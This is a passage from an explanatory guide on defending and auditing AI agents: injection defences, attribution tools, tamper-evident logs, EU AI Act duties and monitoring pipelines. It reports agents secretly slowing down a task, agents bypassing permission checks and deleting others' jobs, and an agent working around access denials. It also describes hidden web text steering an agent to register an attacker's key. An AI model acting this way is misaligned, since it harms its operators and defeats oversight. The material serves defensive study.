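The planning model can check whether an email contains an invoice from the packaging supplier and, if so, pay the account on the register. The new account number keeps its untrusted label wherever the agent copies it, so FIDES blocks any payment to it. A malicious email could still cause the second model to pick the wrong supplier or miss an invoice, but it couldn't direct a payment to an account outside the register.

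The firm has to write the payment rule carefully, because FIDES can also allow a trusted decision to use untrusted details. This looser rule is useful when an agent sends the manager a summary of some emails, since the recipient has to be trusted but the text doesn't. If the firm applied it to payments and treated the account number as a detail, the agent would pay the fraudster without breaking any rule.

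The labels must also be right. A mail server can verify the address an email came from, so a firm might decide to trust mail from its regular suppliers. It would then also trust a fraudster who had broken into a supplier's mailbox. The strict rule avoids this, but it also blocks genuine changes of bank until the manager has phoned the supplier and updated the register.

#### The cost in completed tasks

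Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with attacks planted in the data. Against an ordinary agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded, while none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. This is partly because the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that any of the attacks used. A real firm would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

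The protection cost a lot of completed tasks, even with no attack under way:

| Kind of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

An ordinary agent with only label rules added does badly in three of the four areas, because a single untrusted email in its context makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids some of this by keeping such text out of the context, but it completed only about half of the banking tasks. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

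Some of the other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up the placeholders, and a better model makes fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models are much stronger than either, so FIDES probably causes fewer failures today. But in 44% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on the content of the data, and a stronger model can't complete those that the rules forbid. Paying invoices avoids this problem if the agent starts from the firm's orders and uses emails only to confirm that an invoice has arrived.

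### Tracing an action back to its source

After someone finds a suspicious payment, they still have to find the text that caused it. They can search the transcript for the account number, but a text search doesn't work if the agent did something that copies no text, such as deleting a file or leaving an invoice unpaid. Tracing tools look for the passages that influenced the model's output, whether or not the output repeats them.

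*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches the context for the passages that contributed most to a model's output. It cuts the context into passages of about 100 words and divides them into a few groups. It measures how much each group raises the probability that the model would produce the same output, keeps the groups with the highest scores, splits each in half and measures again. It stops when each remaining group is a single passage.

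*AttnTrace* avoids most of this work by using attention weights, the numbers in a model that indicate how strongly each earlier word affects the next one. These weights are noisy, so the tool counts only the highest few in each passage. When several planted passages lead to the same output, they split the attention and each looks less important, so the tool repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of passages and averages the results.

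Both methods faced the same test, on documents averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words. The researchers inserted a planted instruction five times in each, and each method returned the five passages it considered most responsible for the model's wrong answer:

| Method | Returned passages that were planted | Planted passages found | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TracLLM* | 94–98% | 77–84% | 6–11 minutes |
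| *AttnTrace* | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 seconds |
| Scoring each passage on its own | 94–98% | 77–83% | 4–5 seconds |
| Asking the model which passages it used | 21–25% | 16–22% | 2–3 seconds |

The share of planted passages found looks low mainly because the inserted text often ran across two passages, so there were more than five to find, but the methods could return only five.

Asking the model for its sources was quick but nearly useless, at least with the small model in this test. An attacker can also plant instructions to cite the wrong passage. Scoring each passage on its own worked as well as *TracLLM* and was much faster, but it can fail when two passages have an effect only together. For example, one email might contain an account number and another a request to use it. In a test with such pairs, *TracLLM* and *AttnTrace* both found 98% of the planted passages, but *TracLLM* took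 more than six minutes and *AttnTrace* took 21 seconds.

A firm can trace its agent's answers without access to the inside of the model the agent runs on. Wang, Geng and colleagues used a small open model to trace answers from GPT-5 and several Claude models, with similar accuracy. They also gave GPT-4o-mini an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden demand for a favourable review, and *AttnTrace* found the demand in 36 seconds. The invoice mailbox is about 40 times as long as that paper and wouldn't fit in the small model's context, so the manager would need to narrow the search first, perhaps to emails from one supplier.

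#### Tracing what agents do

These tests traced where answers to questions came from. An agent's action is harder to trace because different parts of it can have different sources. The agent may make a payment because the manager requested it, but take the account number from an email. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) therefore have the reviewer ask a specific question, such as where a booking number came from or which policy allowed a cancellation.

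The full system named the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the best of the leading commercial models tested. A reviewer who relied on its first answer would be wrong about one time in three. A ranked list is more useful, because one of the small models behind the system put the right source among its top five 87% of the time, taking about three seconds per question. A reviewer can reasonably read five passages to investigate a payment that already looks wrong.

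*AgentTracer* tries to reconstruct the whole attack. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a project. Hidden text on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and then clear its working memory, while still completing the task. A reviewer who notices the cleared memory has no obvious reason to connect it with the key or the web page. *AgentTracer* starts from the suspicious action and works backwards through the agent's visible reasoning and tool calls. It follows only the steps that depart from the user's request, until it reaches the outside material that started them.

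Yao and colleagues hid 600 recorded attacks among 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. *AgentTracer* identified exactly where the planted text had entered in 94% of the attacks. On a smaller sample of 100, it again scored 94%, while Codex and OpenClaw, used as general-purpose investigators on the same records, scored 70% and 69%. In each case, the researchers told the tools which action was suspicious, which a supervisor has to find out first.

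*AgentTracer* also depends on the agent's visible reasoning. When the researchers linked tool calls only by their order in time, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% on another sample. *AgentTracer* would probably also clear the €4,200 payment, as a check on actions would, because no step departs from the request if the request allows the agent to take the account number from an invoice. For this fraud, searching for the account number and phoning the supplier would work better than any tracing tool.

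If the agent took the number from last month's notes, the search ends at those notes. Yao and colleagues suggest finding the tool call that wrote them and tracing that earlier run the same way. They tried this on 45 attacks that had passed through stored material and found the entry point in more than 85% of them, though they consider the sample too small to generalize from. The method works only if the firm kept the record of the earlier run, including the email as the agent read it.

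## Deciding what to log and how to keep it

A firm has to decide which records to keep before it knows which ones it will need. A *log* is a file or database to which a program adds an entry each time something happens. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activities automatically and in detail. This is an advantage over human staff, since a clerk who paid the wrong account in September may not remember in November which email the account number came from.

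### What an entry should contain

Someone investigating a payment will want to know what instructions the agent had, what it had read, what it did and on whose authority. They will also need the model and settings, and the identity of the sub-agent if one was involved. Each question leads to a field in the log. For the €4,200 payment, the entry might look like this:

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
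| When did this happen? | Run, step and time | September invoices, step 150, 30 September, 14:07:32 |
| What instructions did the agent have? | References to the standing instructions and the user's request | a3f1… and 08d2… ("Pay this month's invoices") |
| What was in front of the model? | A list of everything in the context | List 7c20…, which includes the supplier's email, 91be…, opened at step 38 |
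| What reasoning did it write? | Visible reasoning | "Supplier has new bank details. Use the new account." |
| What did it do? | The exact tool call | Pay €4,200 to the account ending 7731 for invoice 2291 |
| What came back? | The tool result | Accepted, bank reference 55102 |
| On whose authority? | The person who asked, the permission used and any approval | Finance manager, payments up to €10,000, no approval requested |
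| Which model and settings? | Exact versions, available tools and permission mode | Model version, settings file 18, automatic approval |
| Which agent acted? | The agent and whatever started it | Main agent, started by the finance manager |

Codes such as 91be… are references to texts that the firm stores separately.

The context list is easy to overlook. It can be shorter than the list of everything the agent has opened, because compaction removes material. With a context list for every call, Summer Yue could have found the exact point where her instruction to wait for approval disappeared.

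The authority field is useful only if the agent has its own login. If the agent pays through the finance manager's bank login, the bank's record will show the manager making the payment. A separate login also lets the firm set a lower payment limit for the agent than for the manager.

Some log fields may be incomplete. Companies that sell access to models withhold part of the reasoning, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, links this to their wish to stop rivals from training on it. Codex's compacted context also includes an encrypted item that a firm can store but can't read.

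The program around the model should write the log entries, and the agent should have no permission to change or delete them. The program should record each tool call before carrying it out and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the unfinished entry shows that the call, such as a payment, may have gone through.

### Why a list of actions can't explain a compromise

A simpler log would contain only the agent's actions. For the packaging supplier, the important lines would be:

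- Step 38: open email 1187
- Step 150: pay €4,200 to the account ending 7731

These lines would be the same whether the payment was an error, misbehaviour or the result of a compromise. A reviewer can tell which it was only from the text of the email and the firm's instructions.

The manager could go back to the mailbox and read email 1187, if nobody has deleted it. That often isn't possible with other material. A web page can change an hour after the agent reads it, and an attacker can set up a website to show agents one version and people another. The program can also send the model text that is invisible on a person's screen. The log therefore has to keep the text as the model received it.

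Notes that agents leave for later runs, or for each other, belong in the log too. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while searching for training data that would make a model misbehave. One agent was uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques, and said so in the notebook. Others did the same. The automatic scores looked normal throughout, and the researchers found out three days later, when one of them wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook.

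In another case from the same report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a computer cluster with access to very sensitive resources. These agents skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover them. As thezvi recounts, Anthropic noticed only because an agent deleted many jobs belonging to other people. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the team couldn't establish what the agent had intended because logs were missing. Anthropic could stop the agent, but it didn't know whether to treat the deletion as an error or as misbehaviour.

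### How much storage a full record takes

Keeping everything an agent reads can take a lot of storage if the program saves the same text repeatedly. A token of English averages about four characters, at one byte each, so a million tokens take about 4 megabytes (MB). Suppose a run makes 200 calls to the model and its context grows steadily to a million tokens. The average call then sends half a million tokens, or 2 MB. Saving the whole context at every call takes 200 × 2 MB, or 400 MB, nearly all of it repeated text.

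A *hash function* avoids the repetition. It turns a text of any length into a short code, called a hash, and always gives the same code for the same text. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes, and its designers meant it to be infeasible to find two texts with the same code. The log can use hashes as follows:

1. When a new item enters the context, such as an email, the program computes its hash.
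2. If the store has no item under that hash, the program saves the text there.
3. The entry for each model call contains the hash of the previous call's context list and the hashes of any new items.
4. After compaction, the program starts a new list with the summary and whatever else remains.

The run now needs 4 MB for the text. If it contains 2,000 items, their hashes add 64 KB, and the lists and other fields add a little more. An investigator can still rebuild the exact context of any call by following the lists back.

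For a firm with 50 such runs on each of 250 working days, a year of logs takes up 5 terabytes with full copies and about 50 gigabytes with hashes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, the full copies cost $100 a month and the hashed version costs $1. Even $100 is less than the cost of an hour or two of an investigator's time, so cost is a poor reason to leave out what an agent read. Screenshots can add much more data. If an agent that works in a browser saves a half-megabyte screenshot at each of 200 steps, the screenshots take up 100 MB, or 25 times as much as the text does with hashes.

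Hashes also help after an attack. If the firm learns that email 91be… was fraudulent, it can search every run for that hash and find each agent that read the same email. This works only for identical text. Copies sent to different people differ in the recipient's address, so the program should hash the body of a message separately from its address lines. The search will still miss copies if the attacker changes even one word in the body of each.

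### Showing that nobody has changed the log

An intruder who can steer an agent may also try to alter the record, and so may an employee who wants to hide a mistake. Hashes can make such changes visible. Let *e*ᵢ be the *i*-th entry in the log, H the hash function, and || the joining of two pieces of text. The program computes a running hash for each entry:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *e*ᵢ)

Each running hash is computed from the new entry and the previous running hash, so it depends on every earlier entry. If someone edits entry 150 to make it look as if the €4,200 went to the supplier's old account, anyone who recomputes the chain will get different values for *h*₁₅₀ and every running hash after it.

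A person with full control of the log could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. The firm therefore has to send the latest running hash, say once an hour, to a place that the log's administrators can't alter, such as the external auditor's mailbox. An intruder could still rewrite entries made since the last copy, but changes to older entries would be detected. The firm can also use the copies to check whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain that looks valid.

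A hash chain does not prove that the log's entries are true or that the log is complete. If the agent falsely writes that a supplier confirmed a new account by phone, the chain will preserve that statement exactly. A payment that the logging program never recorded will leave no gap in the hashes.

To check that its log is complete, the firm needs a record that somebody else keeps. The bank has its own list of payments, the mail server may record which messages the agent opened, and the bill for the model shows how much the firm used it. If the bank lists 61 payments and the log has 60, one is missing from the log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recommends that both the organisation running an agent and the providers of its tools keep logs, mainly because each learns different things from them. Two separate logs are also much harder to falsify than one, provided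 the agent can't write to both.

### Eleven months without a record

A log can also fail because of an ordinary setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed such a failure in the logging of chats with contractors, and a log of agent runs could stop in the same way.

Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that might help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million unfiltered exchanges there. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious exchanges.

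The raw conversations survived, so Anthropic could go back to them. Reading 133 million exchanges at a minute each would take one person more than a thousand working years, so Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, go through everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Transcripts | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
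| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards, as part of testing | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes. This is reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the conversations that mattered. Anthropic concluded that there were now more likely to be other gaps of this kind that it didn't know about.

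Anthropic might have noticed the gap sooner by estimating how many entries the log should contain. Hundreds of the flagged transcripts came from people trying to provoke the model, so a working log would presumably have had plenty of entries, and an empty one should have looked suspicious. Without such an estimate, an empty log looks much like good behaviour. Anthropic's previous risk report, published while the gap was open, hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk.

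*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that no single setting should control both blocking and logging. A firm may have good reasons to switch off a block, for example during a test, but that is when it most needs a record. The commentary also proposes that a separate service write a receipt for each request before letting it through. A program can then compare the number of receipts with the number of log entries and raise an alarm if they differ. For the invoice agent, the payment system could refuse any payment without a receipt, so a broken log would stop the payments and somebody would notice the same day.

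Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports wider monitoring of the company's internal agents and new controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. According to thezvi, the company also plans to gather the logs of all critical AI development in one place. Central storage makes a missing source easier to spot, but only if someone keeps a list of the expected sources.

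### Identifying agents across organisations

The firm's log covers only its own systems. The bank may not know that an agent sent a payment request, and a supplier may not know that an agent wrote the email it is answering. If each keeps a separate record, an investigator needs a way to connect them.

Chan and colleagues proposed *agent identifiers*, which are labels attached to what an agent sends out, such as an extra line in a request to a bank's computer. The designer has to decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. A general label is enough for a person who wants to know if they are talking to a machine, but a bank investigating a payment needs one that identifies the particular agent.

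A specific identifier can lead to an *agent card*, a description of the agent that might include the underlying model, its test results and past incidents, its tools and permissions, and the people or companies responsible for it. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams, looks up the identifier in the transactions, and asks the company operating the agent to investigate or shut it down. A bank could refuse requests from agents whose cards don't meet its security standards.

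Parts of this now exist. In 2025, OpenAI began adding cryptographic signatures to its ChatGPT agent's web requests so that websites can verify where the requests came from. The signature identifies only the product, not the run or user, so it would help a bank recognise the agent but not find the relevant log entry. The same year, Google published a payment protocol in which a user signs a statement of what an agent may buy, and the statement is sent with the purchase.

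An identifier also can't show whether an agent is compromised. The invoice agent would attach its usual identifier to the €4,200 payment, because it is still the firm's agent. The identifier would help the bank and the firm match their records afterwards. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no reason to attach an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power might have to help detect large operations of that kind.

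### Common formats for agent records

If every product names its records differently, a firm that uses three agents has to translate between three logs. The open-source project OpenTelemetry is trying to solve this by developing common formats for records of what software does. Its basic unit is the *span*, which records one operation from start to finish and can sit inside a larger span. A whole run could be one span containing a smaller one for each model call and each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agents built around models.

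The format is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five versions. One version renamed the field for the company that supplies the model, and later ones added records for document lookups, reasoning token use, and tools connected through MCP, a widely used standard for linking agents to other software. TrueFoundry (2026), which sells software for running AI systems, found that the format still had no official release on 21 August 2026. OpenTelemetry says existing products should keep using their older version unless the user chooses the new one, so two up-to-date products can record the same fact under different names. A firm that adopts the format should therefore record the version in every entry.

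A more serious problem for investigating a compromise is that the conventions make recording the text optional. By default, a product that follows them records that a model call took place, how long it lasted and how many tokens it used, but not the instructions, inputs or outputs. This default protects private data and suits an engineer who wants to know why a program is slow, but the invoice agent's record would omit the fraudulent email. The firm has to switch on content recording, or store the text separately and put references to it in the spans, which OpenTelemetry also allows.

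In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. It deals with AI systems in general, so a firm that runs agents would still have to make sure its log covers sub-agents, compaction and saved notes.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides duties between *providers*, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and *deployers*, which use it. Four articles matter most for logs, and all four apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

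| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | People must be able to oversee the system, override its output and stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias |
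| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |

Other laws can change the six months, data protection law in particular, and banks keep these logs under the rules for financial records.

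None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in June. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the invoice agent probably won't be high-risk when the rules start. The same agent could become high-risk if the firm also has it screen job applications from the mailbox. The firm would then take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, because it would have changed what the system is for. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft European Commission guidelines that would make it hard for sellers of general-purpose agents to avoid the high-risk class with a disclaimer. The seller would have to exclude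 high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets out what the logs are for, but it lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the Act leaves open whether a provider must record everything an agent read. A provider could argue that a list of the agent's actions is enough, though that would be little help in identifying the risk of prompt injection.

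The phrase "under its control" creates another gap. The full context may be with the company that runs the model, the tool calls with the agent's maker, and the approvals with the firm. Each could keep its own part for six months without anyone having the whole record. *Regulating AI Agents* criticizes the Act as a whole on similar grounds, arguing that disclosure duties don't solve the problem of responsibility split among many companies. A firm can deal with this by requiring in its contracts that each supplier use the same run number and hand over its part of a run's record on request.

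### Private data and secrets in the log

A complete log of the invoice agent contains a copy of much of the accounts mailbox. Besides invoices, it may include an employee's sick note, a supplier's home address, and a password. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it. Chan and colleagues note that agents' logs may count as personal data under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. They also warn that governments, or the companies that run agents for users, could abuse such information to watch people's personal activities.

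A program can redact sensitive details before it writes a log entry. This works well for passwords and access keys, which an investigator rarely needs to see. But a program that looks for known patterns will miss a password written in an ordinary sentence, so the firm should also keep passwords out of the agent's context where it can. The program shouldn't remove account numbers, because the manager has to search for one to trace the €4,200. It can instead replace each number with a consistent label, such as "account 17", and store the list that matches labels to numbers elsewhere.

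A plain hash is a poor label for this purpose. An account number at a known bank may have only ten digits, and a modern graphics card can hash all ten billion possibilities in seconds to find the match. Adding a key to the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records a person can see and in how much detail. Most staff might see only totals, such as payments per day. An investigator might have to name a run and give a reason before opening it, and a second person might have to agree. The firm should also log who reads the log. Unlike redaction, restricting access leaves the evidence intact, but it doesn't help if an intruder copies all the records.

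Some model companies offer to monitor business customers' traffic as it passes while keeping little or no log of it. Google's version kept data for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote. Anthropic requires traffic to its most capable class of models to be kept for 30 days, and deletes nearly all of it afterwards. These periods apply to the model company's copy, and customers can keep their own for longer.

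Keeping logs for 30 days would be too short for the invoice fraud. The agent pays the false account on 30 September, saves the number in its notes, and uses it again for October's payment. The real supplier might not send a reminder until the middle of November, when the log no longer contains the email. Chan and colleagues note that harm can appear after a run has ended, or in another agent that continues its work, so the log may have to outlast the agent.

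Different parts of the record can have different lifetimes:

| Part of the record | Who can open it | How long the firm keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| The text the agent read and its visible reasoning | Two named investigators, one run at a time | Six months |
| Tool calls, approvals, settings and hashes | Finance and IT staff | As long as the accounts |
| Passwords and access keys | Nobody | Removed before storage |

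The retention periods are a judgement based on how long this kind of fraud usually takes to surface. If the log entries contain references to the emails and not the emails themselves, the firm can delete an email's text after six months, or earlier if the law requires it, and the hash chain remains valid. If the supplier's bank later produces a copy of the fraudulent message, the firm can hash it and see whether the agent read it. Once anyone suspects a payment, the firm should suspend deletion for every run that might be connected with it. Otherwise, automatic clean-up will keep removing evidence while people decide whether to investigate.

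## Using AI models to monitor agents

People don't have time to read all of an agent's transcripts, so a firm can have an AI model read them and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Companies now typically have one leading model check the actions and reasoning of another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute tests advanced models before their release.

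Auto mode's classifier is a *blocking* monitor, because it allows or blocks an action before the action takes effect. An *offline* monitor reads the transcript afterwards. Offline monitors can spend longer on each run, so companies use them to search very large numbers of runs for a few bad ones.

### The pipeline

A monitoring pipeline might have three stages:

1. A cheap model reads every run and passes on those that might be bad.
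2. A stronger model reads these more carefully and discards most of them.
3. People read what remains and decide what to do.

Screening runs with a cheap model first saves money. If the stronger model costs ten times as much per token, and the cheap one sends it 2% of runs, then using both costs 1 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.2 times as much as using the cheap model alone. Using the stronger model on every run would cost 10 times as much as using the cheap one.

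Anthropic uses a similar pipeline for its own staff's agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes two offline monitors built on Claude models. One reads only what the agent wrote, while the other also reads what the agent was responding to. The monitors cover all of some kinds of traffic and as little as 0.02% of others. A second stage removes likely false alarms, and about 50 runs a week reach human researchers.

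### How many alarms are false

Suppose agents complete 10 million runs, of which 100 are bad. The first stage flags 95% of the bad runs and 2% of the harmless ones, so it passes on 95 bad runs and about 200,000 harmless ones. The second stage flags 95% of those bad runs and 5% of those harmless ones. Reviewers then receive 90 bad runs and about 10,000 harmless ones. The whole pipeline catches 90% of the bad runs and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

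At five minutes each, the alarms take about 840 hours to review, or 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. Fewer than one in a hundred is real. If *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With one bad run in 100,000, half the alarms would be real only if the pipeline flagged about one harmless run in 110,000. A firm can reduce false alarms by flagging only the most suspicious runs, but it will then miss more bad ones. The trade-off might look like this, with invented catch rates:

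| Harmless runs flagged | Bad runs caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 841 hours |
| 0.01% | 70 | 1,000 | 89 hours |
| 0.001% | 40 | 100 | 12 hours |

Five minutes per alarm is also optimistic. People who marked errors in agent transcripts with AI suggestions took between 8 and 30 minutes per run. At 20 minutes per alarm, checking the alarms in the first row would take about 3,360 hours.

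The rates for the second stage have to come from runs that the first stage flagged. The harmless runs in that group are the ones that look most like bad runs, so a model that rarely raises a false alarm on ordinary runs may do so often on these. The second stage also can't recover the five bad runs that the first stage discarded.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 70% of the 90 bad runs they receive, the firm finds 63 of the original 100. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may well do worse, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Anthropic found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. As a result, the flawed environments stayed in use longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

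A firm should therefore measure how many bad runs make it through the entire pipeline to a human reviewer. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag test attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. In the example above, quoting the first stage's 95% would overstate the pipeline's catch rate by half.

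### OpenAI's five months of monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that the monitor, built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model, reads each run within 30 minutes of its end. The monitor has access to the whole conversation, including tool results and visible reasoning. It gives each suspicious run a category and severity, and alerts people who can investigate.

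Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Staff deliberately provoking the agents triggered many of these. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, OpenAI's monitor raised a moderate alert on at most one run in 20,000, compared with about one in 1,000 for the pipeline in the worked example. OpenAI's total comes to about 46 alerts a week, close to the 50 runs a week that Anthropic's researchers review. This may be a coincidence, but a company can also adjust its alert threshold to fit the time its reviewers have, so the number of alerts is poor evidence of how often agents misbehave.

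The alerts were still useful. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer. The monitor also found incidents that OpenAI thinks would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

#### What the alerts can't show about misses

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 alerts were genuine misbehaviour. OpenAI would have received the same 500 alerts whether the monitor caught 90% of such cases and missed about 56, or caught 5% and missed 9,500.

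The absence of any alert at the highest level has the same weakness. If *k* runs that warranted one occurred and the monitor catches each with probability *c*, the chance that it flags none of them is (1 − *c*)^*k*. A monitor with a 90% catch rate would miss both of two such runs only 1% of the time, while one with a 10% catch rate would miss all of ten such runs 35% of the time. The absence of alerts is therefore reassuring only if there is other evidence that the monitor is good at catching this kind of behaviour.

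OpenAI offers some evidence of this, since its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported as worrying. GovAI objects that this shows little if employees notice only obvious cases. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers gives the objection some support, because the testers were much worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. If people and monitors tend to overlook the same things, comparing them will make both look better than they are.

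Reading unflagged runs at random would avoid this problem, but bad runs are too rare for that to be practical. In the worked example, ten bad runs remain among nearly 10 million that the pipeline didn't flag. A reviewer would have to read about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of including a bad one. Companies therefore test their monitors on attacks they wrote themselves. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score on one such test, but the company acknowledges that the test was easier than real work in several respects, and that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use.

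### Summarising the summaries

Some problems are visible only across many runs, so a monitor that scores each run separately will miss them. Anthropic has caught several attacks through compromised customer accounts only by looking at many requests over time, according to ai.rud.is. *Hierarchical summarisation* is a way to give a human reviewer this wider view. For a firm with 1,000 agent runs a day, it could work as follows:

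1. A model summarises each run in 100 words, which produces 100,000 words. An average reader would need seven hours for these.
2. The model sorts the summaries into 20 groups of similar tasks and writes 200 words about each group. This takes 17 minutes to read.
3. The model condenses the 20 group summaries into one page for the reviewer.
4. If something on the page looks odd, the reviewer opens the group summary, then the summary of the run, then the transcript.

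Group summaries can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. For example, one might show that agents in three departments kept failing to open the same folder and had started copying files from a backup. No single run would look serious enough to raise an alarm, and the firm might have no rule about backups.

Each level of summary leaves things out. If each level keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail survives three levels 73% of the time. A detail that looks ordinary is much less likely to survive. A natural summary of the invoice run would be "paid 60 invoices, no errors", and nothing above that level could lead the reviewer to the packaging supplier's new account. If the summarising model relies on the agent's closing report, it will also repeat any false claim in that report.

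The firm can reduce these losses by requiring each summary to answer fixed questions, such as which accounts received money for the first time, what the agent deleted, and which restrictions it ran into. Ordinary software can extract some of the answers from the tool calls. Each answer should include the number of the step it came from, so that a reviewer can check it. The firm should also check that the groups include every run. If the 20 groups cover only 990 of the 1,000 runs, somebody should look for the other ten.

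Hierarchical summarisation works better for noticing trends than for catching a single wrong payment, so it is a useful addition to the alarm pipeline but a poor replacement for it.

### Monitors and long transcripts

An AI model can take in a long transcript much faster than a person, but it may not judge it well. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this on a task much like the invoice example. An agent had to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed each of her friends and pay them. The researchers planted one of four faults in the transcripts:

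| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong address | The agent pays an email address that differs by one letter from the one the user gave |
| Wrong person | The user asks the agent to pay the head of logistics, whom a file identifies as Jake, but the agent pays Olivia |
| Split payment | The agent makes three payments of $3,100 in place of one forbidden payment of $9,500 |
| Broken restriction | The user allows spending only on the resort, but the agent takes money from the dining budget |

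Each bad transcript had a harmless version without the fault. The researchers inserted unrelated emails and file searches to vary the transcripts' length from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. The monitor gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the gap between the average scores of the bad and harmless transcripts.

When the monitor read the whole transcript at once, the gap between its scores for bad and harmless transcripts narrowed as transcripts grew. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, it sometimes scored harmless transcripts higher than bad ones. Above 50,000, the gap had nearly vanished for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the researchers studied most closely. Changing the alarm threshold wouldn't help at that point, because the scores no longer separated harmless transcripts from bad ones.

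Yang and colleagues then divided the work between two models. The first made a short list of relevant facts from the transcript, without judging them. The second read only this list, which they call a *ledger*, and gave the score. For most of the faults, the gap stayed above 1.5 points even in the longest transcripts. A ledger for the invoice agent might list each supplier, the account the agent paid, the account on the register and the source of the account number. The false bank details would then be in one of 60 lines instead of one of 2,000 emails.

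The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little from the ledger on the harder faults. The ledger's neutral wording could also hide a problem, since three payments of $3,100 look routine in a plain list.

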